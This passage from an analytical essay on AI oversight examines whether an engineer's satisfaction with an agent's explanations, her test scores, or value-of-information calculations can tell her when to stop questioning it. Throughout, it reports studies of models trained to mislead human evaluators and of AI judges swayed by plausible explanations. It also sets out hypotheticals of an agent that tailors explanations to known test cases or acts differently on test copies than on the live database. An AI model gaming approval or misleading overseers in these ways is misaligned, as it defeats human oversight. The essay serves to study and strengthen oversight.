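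Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the two reading experiments, using full passages and a newer model. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of gaming. When they reintroduced the missing text problem but kept the newer model, training still did not raise the score while lowering accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluations, and they had the computing budget to repair only this one experiment.

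The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, because its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length. That might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. But the critics write in an earlier version of their critique, the LessWrong post *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect. So the rise from 31.3% to 45.7% still stands, though nobody seems to have replicated it and it comes from a small model that is now well out of date.

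In a reply in the same post, the original team says that cutting off text is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real judges don't have time to check long documents. The 2024 paper mentions neither choice, so the reply is a weak defence of the claim to have studied ordinary training. But it makes the experiment more relevant to an overseer. A judge who has never seen the passage can reward an argument only for how it sounds, and much the same is true of an engineer who has never seen the customer records. The setup described as a "bug" would therefore be a reasonable model of training in which her approval is the reward.

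Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues trained. If that holds more widely, an auditor who finds no sign of planned deception has learned little about whether selection has made the explanations misleading.

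### Rewards in use

Most models don't learn from each conversation, so an engineer who clicks "approve" doesn't directly reward the agent she is reviewing. Her click matters later if the company trains on approvals or keeps whichever version gets approved most. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products. They question how strong the effect is when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

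Training may also give a model the habit of defending its answers. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation or asked for a justification, the model usually defended it rather than reconsidering, and the harder they pushed, the more persuasion its replies contained. An overseer who keeps asking "why" may therefore get more advocacy without getting more evidence.

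The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model didn't necessarily fail by defending its recommendation, since a business student might do the same. This limited objection seems right, so the study is better evidence of how a model from that period responded to doubt than of whether its answers were wrong.

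The premise about rewards would be false if approval alone earned the model nothing. A company could delay the reward until it knew whether the deletion had done any harm, or give just as much credit for a request the engineer refused because the agent had pointed out a problem. Either approach would require someone to find out afterwards what the right decision was.

### False answers that satisfy people

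Evidence that false explanations can convince people is much stronger, although most of it comes from models that researchers told to mislead.

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people made 23,840 judgements about whether news headlines and trivia statements were true. They rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of these explanations defended the wrong verdict.

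In the main results, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation moved belief a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the wrong direction, respectively. Deceptive explanations also changed belief more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

That last comparison is the one in the paper's title, but it is the weaker finding. In the published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) count only the 589 people who judged headlines, and note that they did not preregister this comparison. The result may also be partly an effect of the scale. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three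 after a deceptive one. If people start out mostly right, deceptive explanations will cause bigger changes even when they are no more convincing. The comparison with bare verdicts doesn't have this problem, because both groups were pushed in the same direction.

More recent evidence suggests that true and false arguments are about equally persuasive. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against it. With the model's safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.7 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard model produced similar changes (11.9 up and 12.9 down).

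Costello and colleagues also asked people to rate the conversation, which comes closer to measuring satisfaction. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. They had all chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model arguing against the theory was also contradicting them, which may explain why they liked it less. An overseer who hopes to finish a task is in a similar position when an agent tells her the task is safe.

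A satisfying explanation can also misstate the model's reasons even when its conclusion is true. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a convincing explanation may not reflect what produced the answer, and cites two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even though its answer was wrong. This would happen to the engineer if the records really were duplicates but the agent had proposed deleting them to free up disk space. Approving the deletion would do no harm this time, but she would have the wrong idea of what the agent will delete next.

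This premise would be false if overseers could tell good explanations from bad ones, and sometimes they partly can. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI system's help. When they saw only its predictions, they agreed with 62.5% of the correct ones and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones. With a language model's explanations, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. People also rated these explanations most favourably, so satisfaction and accuracy rose together.

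A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation against the text. The engineer can't do that with a claim about how the agent drew its sample. Even on the LSAT, people failed to recover from more than half of the wrong predictions.

### When the judge is another AI

Companies increasingly use AI models to judge other models' answers, both in training and in testing. If plausible explanations could not mislead these judges, the judges could supply a reward that is hard to game. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested this with 14 models that can read images. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers changed only the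 explanation that came with each answer.

Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% with an ordinary justification and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. They also rejected fewer right answers, down from 23.3% to 12.6% with an ordinary justification. So the explanations mostly made the judges more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, and Cai and colleagues found no clear change in their average ability to tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so someone who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice that the judges were rejecting fewer errors.

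Text with the form of an explanation but no specific content instead made the judges slightly stricter, unlike the placebic explanations that sometimes persuade people. The explanations also did not need to be manipulative. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, about as much as a plain justification did. This fits selection, in which a model produces ordinary explanations for whatever answer it has and no one is trying to mislead.

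Two of the six proprietary models used as judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more of the wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna was misled on a separate set of images. The open-weight models were the most affected, with an average drop of about 20 points. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average, but the effect varied greatly between models. Walsh's article recommends using AI judges to criticise other models' outputs. On this evidence, a company would first need to test whether its judge becomes more lenient when it reads an explanation.

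### What capability adds

How much the engineer learns from being satisfied depends on how likely an explanation is to satisfy her when the claim is true and when it is false. A toy example shows how selecting among explanations affects these probabilities. Suppose 80% of the agent's claims are true, and a single explanation satisfies her 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Now suppose the agent drafts *n* explanations, accurately predicts which would satisfy her, and shows her only one that would, if there is one. If the drafts are independent, she is satisfied with probability 1 − 0.4ⁿ when the claim is true and 1 − 0.8ⁿ when it is false.

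| Drafts | True claims that satisfy her | False claims that satisfy her | Chance that a satisfying claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 92% |
| 3 | 94% | 49% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99% | 89% | 82% |
| 30 | over 99% | over 99% | 80% |

If an agent writes 30 drafts of an explanation and picks the one most likely to satisfy the overseer, she learns nothing new from being satisfied. Training can have the same effect by trying out many kinds of explanation in advance and reinforcing those that satisfied overseers, so the agent doesn't have to write the drafts on the spot.

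The engineer is better off if she sees the failures. Suppose the agent sends her each draft in turn, the first two leave her unsatisfied and the third satisfies her. The chance that the claim is true is then 75%, lower than the 80% she started with. A false claim is more likely than a true one to need three attempts. So an overseer who keeps asking until something satisfies her should count the answers that didn't. (Real answers aren't independent, and a later one may address a better question, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

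In this example, the premise about capability would fail if false explanations almost never satisfied her. If each false draft had a 0.1% chance of satisfying her, a search through ten drafts would succeed only about 1% of the time. A capable model might also gain little from searching among false explanations if it usually had a true one available.

There is little direct evidence on this premise. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training, which shows the effect of the reward rather than of greater capability. Danry and colleagues used only one model, as did Costello and colleagues. The results on AI judges count against the premise, because explicit persuasion worked no better than a plain justification, and the explanations with the strongest rhetoric were no more misleading than the others. Perhaps persuasive skill adds little once an explanation is coherent and specific.

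But capability can make an overseer's satisfaction less reliable without making a model more persuasive. People give more capable agents harder work, and the harder the work is, the less of an explanation an overseer can check. A false explanation is then more likely to satisfy her. This seems to support the premise better than any claim about superhuman persuasion.

Her decisions also don't necessarily get worse. Suppose a new agent is right 99% of the time and its explanations always satisfy her. Her satisfaction is then no evidence that the agent is right, yet 99% of what she approves is correct, compared with 92% for the weaker agent that drafted only once. Her protection comes from the agent's accuracy rather than her satisfaction, so she would do just as well to approve everything unread, and she has no protection in the 1% of cases where the agent is wrong.

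### Honest explanations persuade too

A defender of the rule can point out that true explanations also satisfy people. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, arguing against conspiracy theories changed minds, and it produced large changes more often than arguing for them did. After talking with the unrestricted model, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for one.

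This is good news for anyone with an honest agent, but satisfaction still can't serve as a test of honesty. If true and false arguments persuade equally well, an overseer can't tell which kind they heard from the fact that it persuaded them. The difference in dramatic changes of mind might help a little, but Costello and colleagues found it only in a post hoc analysis, and few approvals involve a dramatic change of mind.

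### Would experts notice?

Expertise helps mainly when it lets the overseer work out the answer for herself. In Palod and colleagues' study of exam problems, people who said they knew the answer to a problem were most accurate at judging the AI's answer when they saw no explanation (80.0% correct) and least accurate when they saw arguments for and against it (61.5%). These groups were small, but there was no sign that explanations improved an expert's judgement.

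Feeling knowledgeable about a claim doesn't mean a person can check it. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. They rated themselves after seeing the headline, so some may have mistaken a familiar story for knowledge. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking weren't clearly better protected either. Explanations of false headlines were less convincing when the stated reason didn't support the verdict, which suggests people can catch bad logic more easily than false facts.

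Persuasive explanations may mislead even overseers who can answer the question themselves. Cai and colleagues gave their judges some easy questions, which they answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own. Persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Those judges were machines, but programmers with relevant experience in the study by Wen and colleagues also missed the trained model's mistakes more often.

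### Would she learn over time?

An engineer who works with the same agent for months might come to recognise its empty answers. *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders* provides some evidence of this. People who faced a language model became less persuaded as the experiment went on, though they may have noticed its style or the novelty may have worn off.

Being harder to persuade is only useful if it applies more to false claims than to true ones. Experience at work can also make people easier to persuade. The reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed approved more of the agents' code over time. The engineer needs to find out which of her approvals were mistakes. The twin whose account disappears will probably complain, and the engineer can then go back to the explanation that satisfied her. But if this deletion happened to do no harm, she may never find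 out that the sample wasn't random. Repeated dealings protect her against falsehoods that eventually come to light, but can leave her more confident about the others.

People can change their minds when errors come to light. After misleading participants about a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told them what had happened and used a second AI conversation to correct the false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment, to below its original level. The correction worked because the researchers knew which participants they had misled. A correction would also come too late for an irreversible deletion.

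### Training for accuracy

Developers could reward models for being right instead of for satisfying people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The rise from 49% to 72% in the repaired experiment by Chandna and colleagues suggests that even a reward based on people's preferences can improve accuracy if the judge and the model both have the information they need.

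A simple instruction can also help. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by only 4.8 points, while its arguments against them lowered belief by 11.2. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to support the theory, it failed to, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to present accurate facts.

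But the remaining 4.8 points show that accuracy is a limited safeguard. An automated fact-checker rated the two sides' claims almost equally accurate (90 and 91 out of 100), and in the most accurate quarter of the conversations, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 8.2 points. The model could mislead people with true statements by choosing which ones to mention. An agent could do this to the engineer by truthfully reporting that it found no errors in 500 matches, without mentioning that it had checked them by comparing the same two fields again. A reward for accurate statements wouldn't penalise that answer. Training would have to reward the agent for leaving her with an accurate understanding, and to measure that, someone would have to ask her questions whose answers they already knew.

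## Stopping when the overseer passes a test

Schools test whether pupils have understood a lesson by asking them questions the examiner can already answer. An overseer could test herself the same way and stop asking "why?" once she can answer questions about the matter correctly, whether or not she feels satisfied.

### Explanation as a transfer of understanding

The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton built a theory of explanation on a similar idea. Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, treats an explanation as a move in a conversation, which succeeds only if understanding passes from the person who has it to the person who asked. In outline:

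1. The hearer asks why something is so, and both sides already accept that it is so.
2. The speaker understands the matter better than the hearer does, and has a fair idea of what she already understands and what she doesn't.
3. The speaker gives a chain of reasoning that leads to the fact in question, and the hearer understands every premise and every step.
4. The hearer now understands what she had failed to understand when she asked.

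A speaker who gets as far as the third step but not the fourth has only attempted an explanation.

Nobody can observe the fourth step, and a person's own confidence is a poor guide to it. Walton therefore models understanding in terms of commitments, which are what each person has openly said or accepted during the conversation. Unlike private beliefs, commitments can be inspected.

A later version of the theory, which Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, summarise, has three stages. The two sides first agree on their starting points, then one explains, and in the closing stage they judge whether understanding has passed. To judge this, they switch to an examination, in which the person who asked for the explanation has to show what she understood. (Here the overseer is the one under examination, unlike in the cross-examination of AI debaters.)

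Suppose the agent has explained that it selected 40,000 records because each matches another on email address and birth date. An examiner could ask the engineer whether the agent would select a record that shares only a birth date with another. She should say no. The examiner could then ask about two records in which both fields are blank. The agent's explanation doesn't settle that, so she should say she doesn't know and ask the agent about it next.

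### A proof that the questions end

*Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) turns Walton's theory into a game with exact rules. The explainer asserts something that both sides accept, and the other player may ask for an explanation. The explainer offers one or admits to having none. The other player then says that she understands or asks about a part that she doesn't.

The game keeps two records. The first lists the statements the explainer is committed to, which makes contradictions easy to spot. The second lists the statements the questioner has not yet understood. A statement goes on the second list when she asks for an explanation of it and comes off when she says she understands. If that list is empty at the end, the explanation counts as successful.

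Arioua and Croitoru prove that every such dialogue ends after finitely many moves, under these conditions:

- The explainer has a finite stock of explanations, and each contains finitely many statements.
- Nobody gives the same reply to the same move twice.
- No explanation uses a statement that is still on the list of things not understood, which prevents circles.
- The questioner never takes back a claim to have understood.

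The proof treats the dialogue as a tree in which each reply branches off from the move it answers. The conditions limit how many branches can leave a move and how long any branch can grow, so the tree must be finite, though it can still be large. If every explanation contained three statements and explanations went four levels deep, the engineer could ask about 120 statements (3 + 9 + 27 + 81) after her first question.

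The dialogue is guaranteed to end, but the questioner may still not understand. In the worst case that Arioua and Croitoru describe, she asks about every statement, receives an explanation each time and understands nothing. They accept that an empty list doesn't establish understanding, since she empties it just by saying that she understands. Their game also lets the players break off to argue about a doubtful statement. If the explainer wins, the statement leaves her list, although losing an argument doesn't show that she understands the statement. They left for future work how such interruptions affect the proof that the dialogue ends, so the proof doesn't cover a dialogue that switches to Walton's examination.

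The conditions also suit a language model poorly. An old-fashioned expert system has a fixed stock of explanations, but a language model can compose a new one on request. A company could cap the number of replies, but then the cap would end the dialogue. The ban on taking back a claim to have understood would also prevent an engineer who realises halfway through an examination that she hadn't understood from saying so. Arioua and Croitoru recognise that people can have an illusion of understanding, and say they set it aside for simplicity.

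People seldom test each other in this way unprompted. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 398 explanation dialogues from sources such as journalists' interviews, chatbot transcripts and court records. They found no stage in which the explainer tested the questioner's understanding; at most, the questioner said that she had understood. They used these dialogues to build a protocol that allows follow-up questions and arguments, and tried it on 14 people who played a computer board game with an advice-giving agent. It fitted 96 of 101 dialogues, although a hidden experimenter followed the protocol when writing the agent's replies. If people usually stop once the questioner claims to understand, an overseer who wants a test will have to require one.

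### Predicting what the agent will do

Researchers in explainable AI use a practical version of the examination called simulatability, which measures how well an explanation lets someone predict what the system will do in new cases. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two forms of it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and predicts what the system would do if the input were different. Under the corresponding stopping rule, the system stops explaining when the overseer can predict its behaviour on new cases well enough.

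Suppose the company now has the agent merge duplicate records instead of deleting them, and the agent has explained how it chooses which records to merge. The engineer takes 20 pairs of records that she hasn't seen, writes down which pairs she expects the agent to merge, and runs the agent on copies. She gets 18 right.

Someone tossing a coin would get at least 18 out of 20 right about once in 5,000 attempts. But with a score of 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the overseer's true accuracy runs from 68% to 99%. At the lower end, she would be wrong about nearly a third of all pairs. A score of 90 out of 100 would narrow the interval to 82% to 95%.

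The coin is also the wrong comparison. If the agent merges 18 of the 20 pairs, anyone who answers "merge" every time scores 18 without reading the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure accuracy with and without the explanation, and divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

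If the engineer scored 16 out of 20 before reading the explanation and 18 after, the normalised gain is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, meaning she made half as many errors. But if she changed only two answers, both would have improved by luck one time in four.

Retaking the test weakens it further. Suppose the overseer's true accuracy is 75% and the pass mark is 18 out of 20. She has a 9% chance of passing on the first attempt, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in five attempts with fresh pairs, even if she learns nothing in between.

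A high score also shows only that she can predict the agent's behaviour, which may be bad. She earns a point if she correctly predicts that the agent will merge the twins' records, even though merging them is a serious fault. She can use the test to find such faults if she also asks whether each merge would be right.

Bodlović and colleagues make a related objection. A doctor who questions a diagnostic AI usually wants to know whether its diagnosis of her patient is correct. She has little use for knowing what the diagnosis would have been if the patient had once been a drug addict. They grant that some of this knowledge matters, because a doctor who can't tell how age or fever affects the diagnosis may be unable to weigh the evidence. The objection has less force for the engineer, because she is approving a policy that the agent will apply to thousands of pairs, most of which she will never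 see.

### Do explanations improve people's predictions?

The way people receive an explanation seems to matter. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) had 200 lay users learn how a machine-learning model classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. One group read a fixed report containing every available explanation. The other group chose questions from a menu and read the answers in a chat window. Everyone then predicted how the model would classify ten people.

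The dialogue group predicted better (*p* = 0.004), although the two groups felt that they understood the model about equally well. The analysis covers only 107 participants, because the researchers excluded people who dropped out, rushed or failed checks on their attention. Within the dialogue group, the best predictors made particularly heavy use of questions about what would happen if one attribute changed. They nevertheless rated the answers to those questions as the least useful. This supports testing an overseer over asking her what helped, and it suggests that "what if?" may be a better question than another "why?". (Keener participants may simply have asked more of everything.)

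People find it harder to predict a language model's behavior from its own explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question. They then showed the participants GPT-4's explanation and asked them to predict again. They collected 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up question.

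| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Overturns an assumption in the original | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
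| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

For people, the improvement was about two more correct predictions in every 100, which could easily be chance, though the paper's abstract calls the improvement consistent. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, a gap between feeling and performance similar to the one in the studies of satisfaction. Some explanations turned right predictions into wrong ones. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted the model's answer about police officers.

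The kind of question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without an explanation, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the kind of question, and explanations raised it by six points at most. The same engineer, given the same explanation, could therefore pass or fail depending on which kinds of question the test's author chose.

AI systems gain more from explanations than people do on such tests. In Hong and Roth's larger set of questions, explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 31 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also warns that AI simulators can bypass the explanation. A company that had an AI model take the test for the engineer might therefore overestimate how much she would learn.

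The more encouraging results from Mayne and colleagues have this limitation, because all five of their predictors were AI models. They tested 18 models' explanations on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information an outsider lacks.

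But all five predictors were wrong after between 5% and 15% of the explanations. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An overseer who believed that it followed this principle would have expected it to drive on again.

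### Training explanations to pass

If a model's explanations predict its behaviour poorly, developers can train the model to make them more accurate. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model how it handled various kinds of request, separately collected its responses to actual requests, and rewarded it when its explanations matched its responses. They could use the reward to change the explanations, the behaviour or both.

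To test the explanations, a second AI model read each stated rule and wrote new requests that the first model would refuse if it followed the rule. Before training, the first model refused only 36% of these. After training that changed the explanations, it refused 92% and still complied with 99% of the requests that the rule allowed. Training that changed the behaviour instead cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%. After that training, however, the explanations made an AI predictor less accurate on a separate set of borderline requests.

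This is direct evidence that training can make explanations more predictive. It also shows how a model can score well on a measure of agreement with explanations that contain little information. Pres and colleagues found that models' explanations often drifted towards the principle "be safe" in every situation. The principle may have been true by the model's own standard of safety, but it was too vague for anyone to predict a refusal from it. A model could also get a perfect score by predicting that it would refuse every request and then doing so. The researchers countered these tendencies by asking for specific conditions, penalising needless refusals, and using a jury of AI judges with different ethical outlooks, which would tend to disagree about a vague rule.

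The engineer's test partly protects against vague explanations. If the agent tells her that it merges records "when appropriate", that won't help her decide whether to write "merge" or "don't merge" beside each pair. This makes her test harder to game than her satisfaction, because a fluent explanation might satisfy her but won't raise her score unless it improves her predictions.

### Who picks the cases?

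The protection weakens if the agent knows the test. An agent that knew which 20 pairs the engineer would use could describe a rule that fitted those pairs and failed elsewhere. If it could recognise the copies, it could follow its stated rule on them and do something else with the live database. Training that rewarded the agent when overseers scored well could teach it to do either.

The engineer can make it harder for the agent to tailor its explanation to the tested pairs, or to treat them differently from the rest, by choosing them last. She first gets the explanation, then has the agent record its decision on every pair in the batch, and only then draws her 20 at random. When the real merge runs, she can use an ordinary program to confirm that it matches the recorded decisions.

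Even honest examiners may choose cases that are too easy. In a pilot study with 80 students, Mindlin and colleagues found that people couldn't apply what they had learned to randomly chosen cases, so the main study used test cases close to the ones taught. This is reasonable for comparing two ways of explaining, but it would overstate the understanding of an overseer who has to handle whatever cases come up. Pres and colleagues noticed a similar problem in training. If a model complies with every request in the data, a vague rule about when it refuses scores as well as an exact one, because no request tests where refusal begins. Cases can also be too far from what was explained. If a model ranks a hummingbird as heavier than a pea, predicting how it would compare a pea with a dollar bill mostly tests whether the overseer knows how heavy the model would rate a dollar bill.

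A random draw avoids favouritism but mostly produces ordinary cases. Even if 240 of the 40,000 pairs belonged to different customers, 20 random pairs would include at least one only about 11% of the time. If the agent had an unmentioned habit that affected 40 pairs, such as ignoring a missing birth date, the draw would include an affected pair about 2% of the time.

The engineer's success at predicting ordinary pairs is evidence that she can predict rare ones only if the agent treats both the same way. It does treat twins the same way. Their records match on both fields, so she could predict that merge from the stated rule if she thought of twins. But the unmentioned habit makes the agent treat some rare pairs differently, and she could predict thousands of ordinary pairs correctly without discovering it.

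There is some evidence that explanations help least where behaviour is unusual. Mayne and colleagues studied routine classifications, while *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined odd behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended requests. It found that the original models' explanations did not help five AI simulators predict how the models would respond to variants of those requests. Training the models to explain themselves better helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations became confident and specific even though they were often wrong. The two papers used different models and tasks, so the comparison is loose. Pres and colleagues also expect their method to miss rare behaviour, and did not test it on deliberately adversarial requests.

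The engineer would do better to set two tests and score them separately. One would use random pairs to estimate how well she predicts the agent's decisions across the whole batch. The other would use awkward pairs, such as records with blank fields, relatives who share an email address, or one customer with two addresses. If the batch contains no such pair, she can make one by editing copies of records. For each awkward pair, she should check whether she predicted the agent's decision and whether that decision was right. She can include only the cases she thinks of, so someone else should help choose them, preferably the colleague who remembers the twins.

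## Stopping when a further answer is not worth its cost

After 20 random pairs and a dozen awkward ones, the engineer could still make up another test, but every test takes time. At some point the next question, even a sensible one, will take more time than she can expect its answer to be worth. Decision theory offers a way to calculate that point, and it makes the length of the chain depend on how serious a mistake would be.

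### Pricing a question

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an answer instead of before it. To calculate it, the engineer first works out the expected payoff of her best choice now. Then, for each answer she might receive, she works out the expected payoff of her best choice after hearing it, and averages these payoffs according to how likely each answer is. The value is the difference:

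Value of a question = E_*y*[max_*a* E(*u*(*a*) | *y*)] − max_*a* E(*u*(*a*)),

where *a* is an action, *u*(*a*) its payoff and *y* the answer. The stopping rule is to stop when no available question is worth more than it costs.

In the earlier request to delete the duplicates, suppose the whole batch is either right or wrong to delete. Approving gains 10 if the deletion is right and loses 200 if it is wrong, rejecting gives 0, and asking a question loses 1. If the chance of error is 4%, approving without asking is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6 on average. If an answer would tell the overseer for certain whether the deletion was right, she would approve only when it was, which is worth 0.96 × 10 = 9.6. The answer therefore adds 8, more than the 1 she loses by asking, so she should ask.

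| Chance of error | Best choice without an answer | Payoff without an answer | Payoff with a perfect answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Approve | 9.37 | 9.97 | 0.6 |
| 1% | Approve | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 4% | Approve | 1.6 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 10% | Reject | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 50% | Reject | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | Reject | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At 0.3%, the overseer should stop and approve, and at 95% she should stop and refuse. A further answer is most valuable at about 4.8%, where approving and refusing have the same expected value.

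An answer that can't affect what she does is worth nothing under this rule, however interesting. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a similar formula for software deciding whether to question its user, and notes that the value can't be positive if the answer would change no belief, permission or payoff. The influence of remote reasons in a loose chain fades, so they are seldom worth asking about.

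But an engineer can apply the rule too narrowly by counting only today's request. Learning how the agent picks duplicates may not change today's decision but could improve the next 20. If it saves 0.4 on each of those, it is worth 8, and skipping the question would be a mistake.

Real answers are also imperfect. Suppose that each question exposes half of any errors that earlier questions missed, and never raises a false alarm. If the chance of error starts at 4%, the first question is worth 4. If it finds nothing, the chance of error falls to about 2% and the second question is worth 2.04. The third is worth 1.03 and the fourth 0.52, so she asks three questions.

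The cost needn't stay at 1 either. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one human, so attention spent on one task is unavailable to the others. In *Cognitive Friction* (2026), which concerns agents' own searches for information, the cost of a search rises with delay and congestion. If the engineer were tired and the third question cost her 1.5, she should stop after the second.

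### When a mistake can't be undone

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists irreversible actions among the cases that need human review. The table shows how much longer the questioning should last when the loss from an error is larger. It changes only the loss, so the chance of error is still 4% and each question still exposes half of the remaining errors.

| Loss if the deletion is wrong | Best choice without questions | Best plan | Expected payoff of the plan |
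|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (a backup exists) | Approve | Ask nothing and approve | 8.80 |
| 200 | Approve | Approve after 3 clean answers | 5.65 |
| 2,000 | Reject | Approve after 6 clean answers | 2.51 |
| 20,000 | Reject | Refuse without asking | 0 |

So a larger loss lengthens the chain up to a point, after which no affordable number of questions would make approval a good bet.

An overseer has to work out the value of asking a series of questions as well as the value of asking just one. In the third row, with 2,000 at stake, she would still refuse after one clean answer, so a single question is worth nothing. If she considered only single questions, she would wrongly stop at once, even though a plan to ask six is worth 2.51.

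She may do even better by changing the action. If a month of soft deletion cut the loss from 200 to 20, she could expect 8.80 by approving without asking anything, compared with 5.65 by asking three questions about a permanent deletion.

### What explanations have been worth to people

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use the same idea to evaluate explanations of AI predictions. They ask how much an explanation improves a specified decision, with stated actions, possible facts and payoffs, and distinguish three quantities:

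- The theoretic value is how much an ideal reasoner would gain from using everything in the case instead of only the base rate.
- The human-complementary value is the part of the available information that people's decisions without the explanation don't already reflect.
- The behavioural value is how much better people actually decide when they see the explanation.

They prove that an explanation computed only from the case and the model's prediction is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such an explanation can help only people who would otherwise miss something in the case. The result applies only partly to the engineer. She hasn't read the 40,000 records or the agent's logs, so the agent's answers may tell her something new.

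Guo and colleagues then re-analysed two experiments in which people judged reviews with an AI system's help. Lai and Tan asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and Bansal and colleagues asked whether reviews of books or beer were positive or negative.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Influential words highlighted | +10 (7 to 13) |
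| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Positive or negative book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

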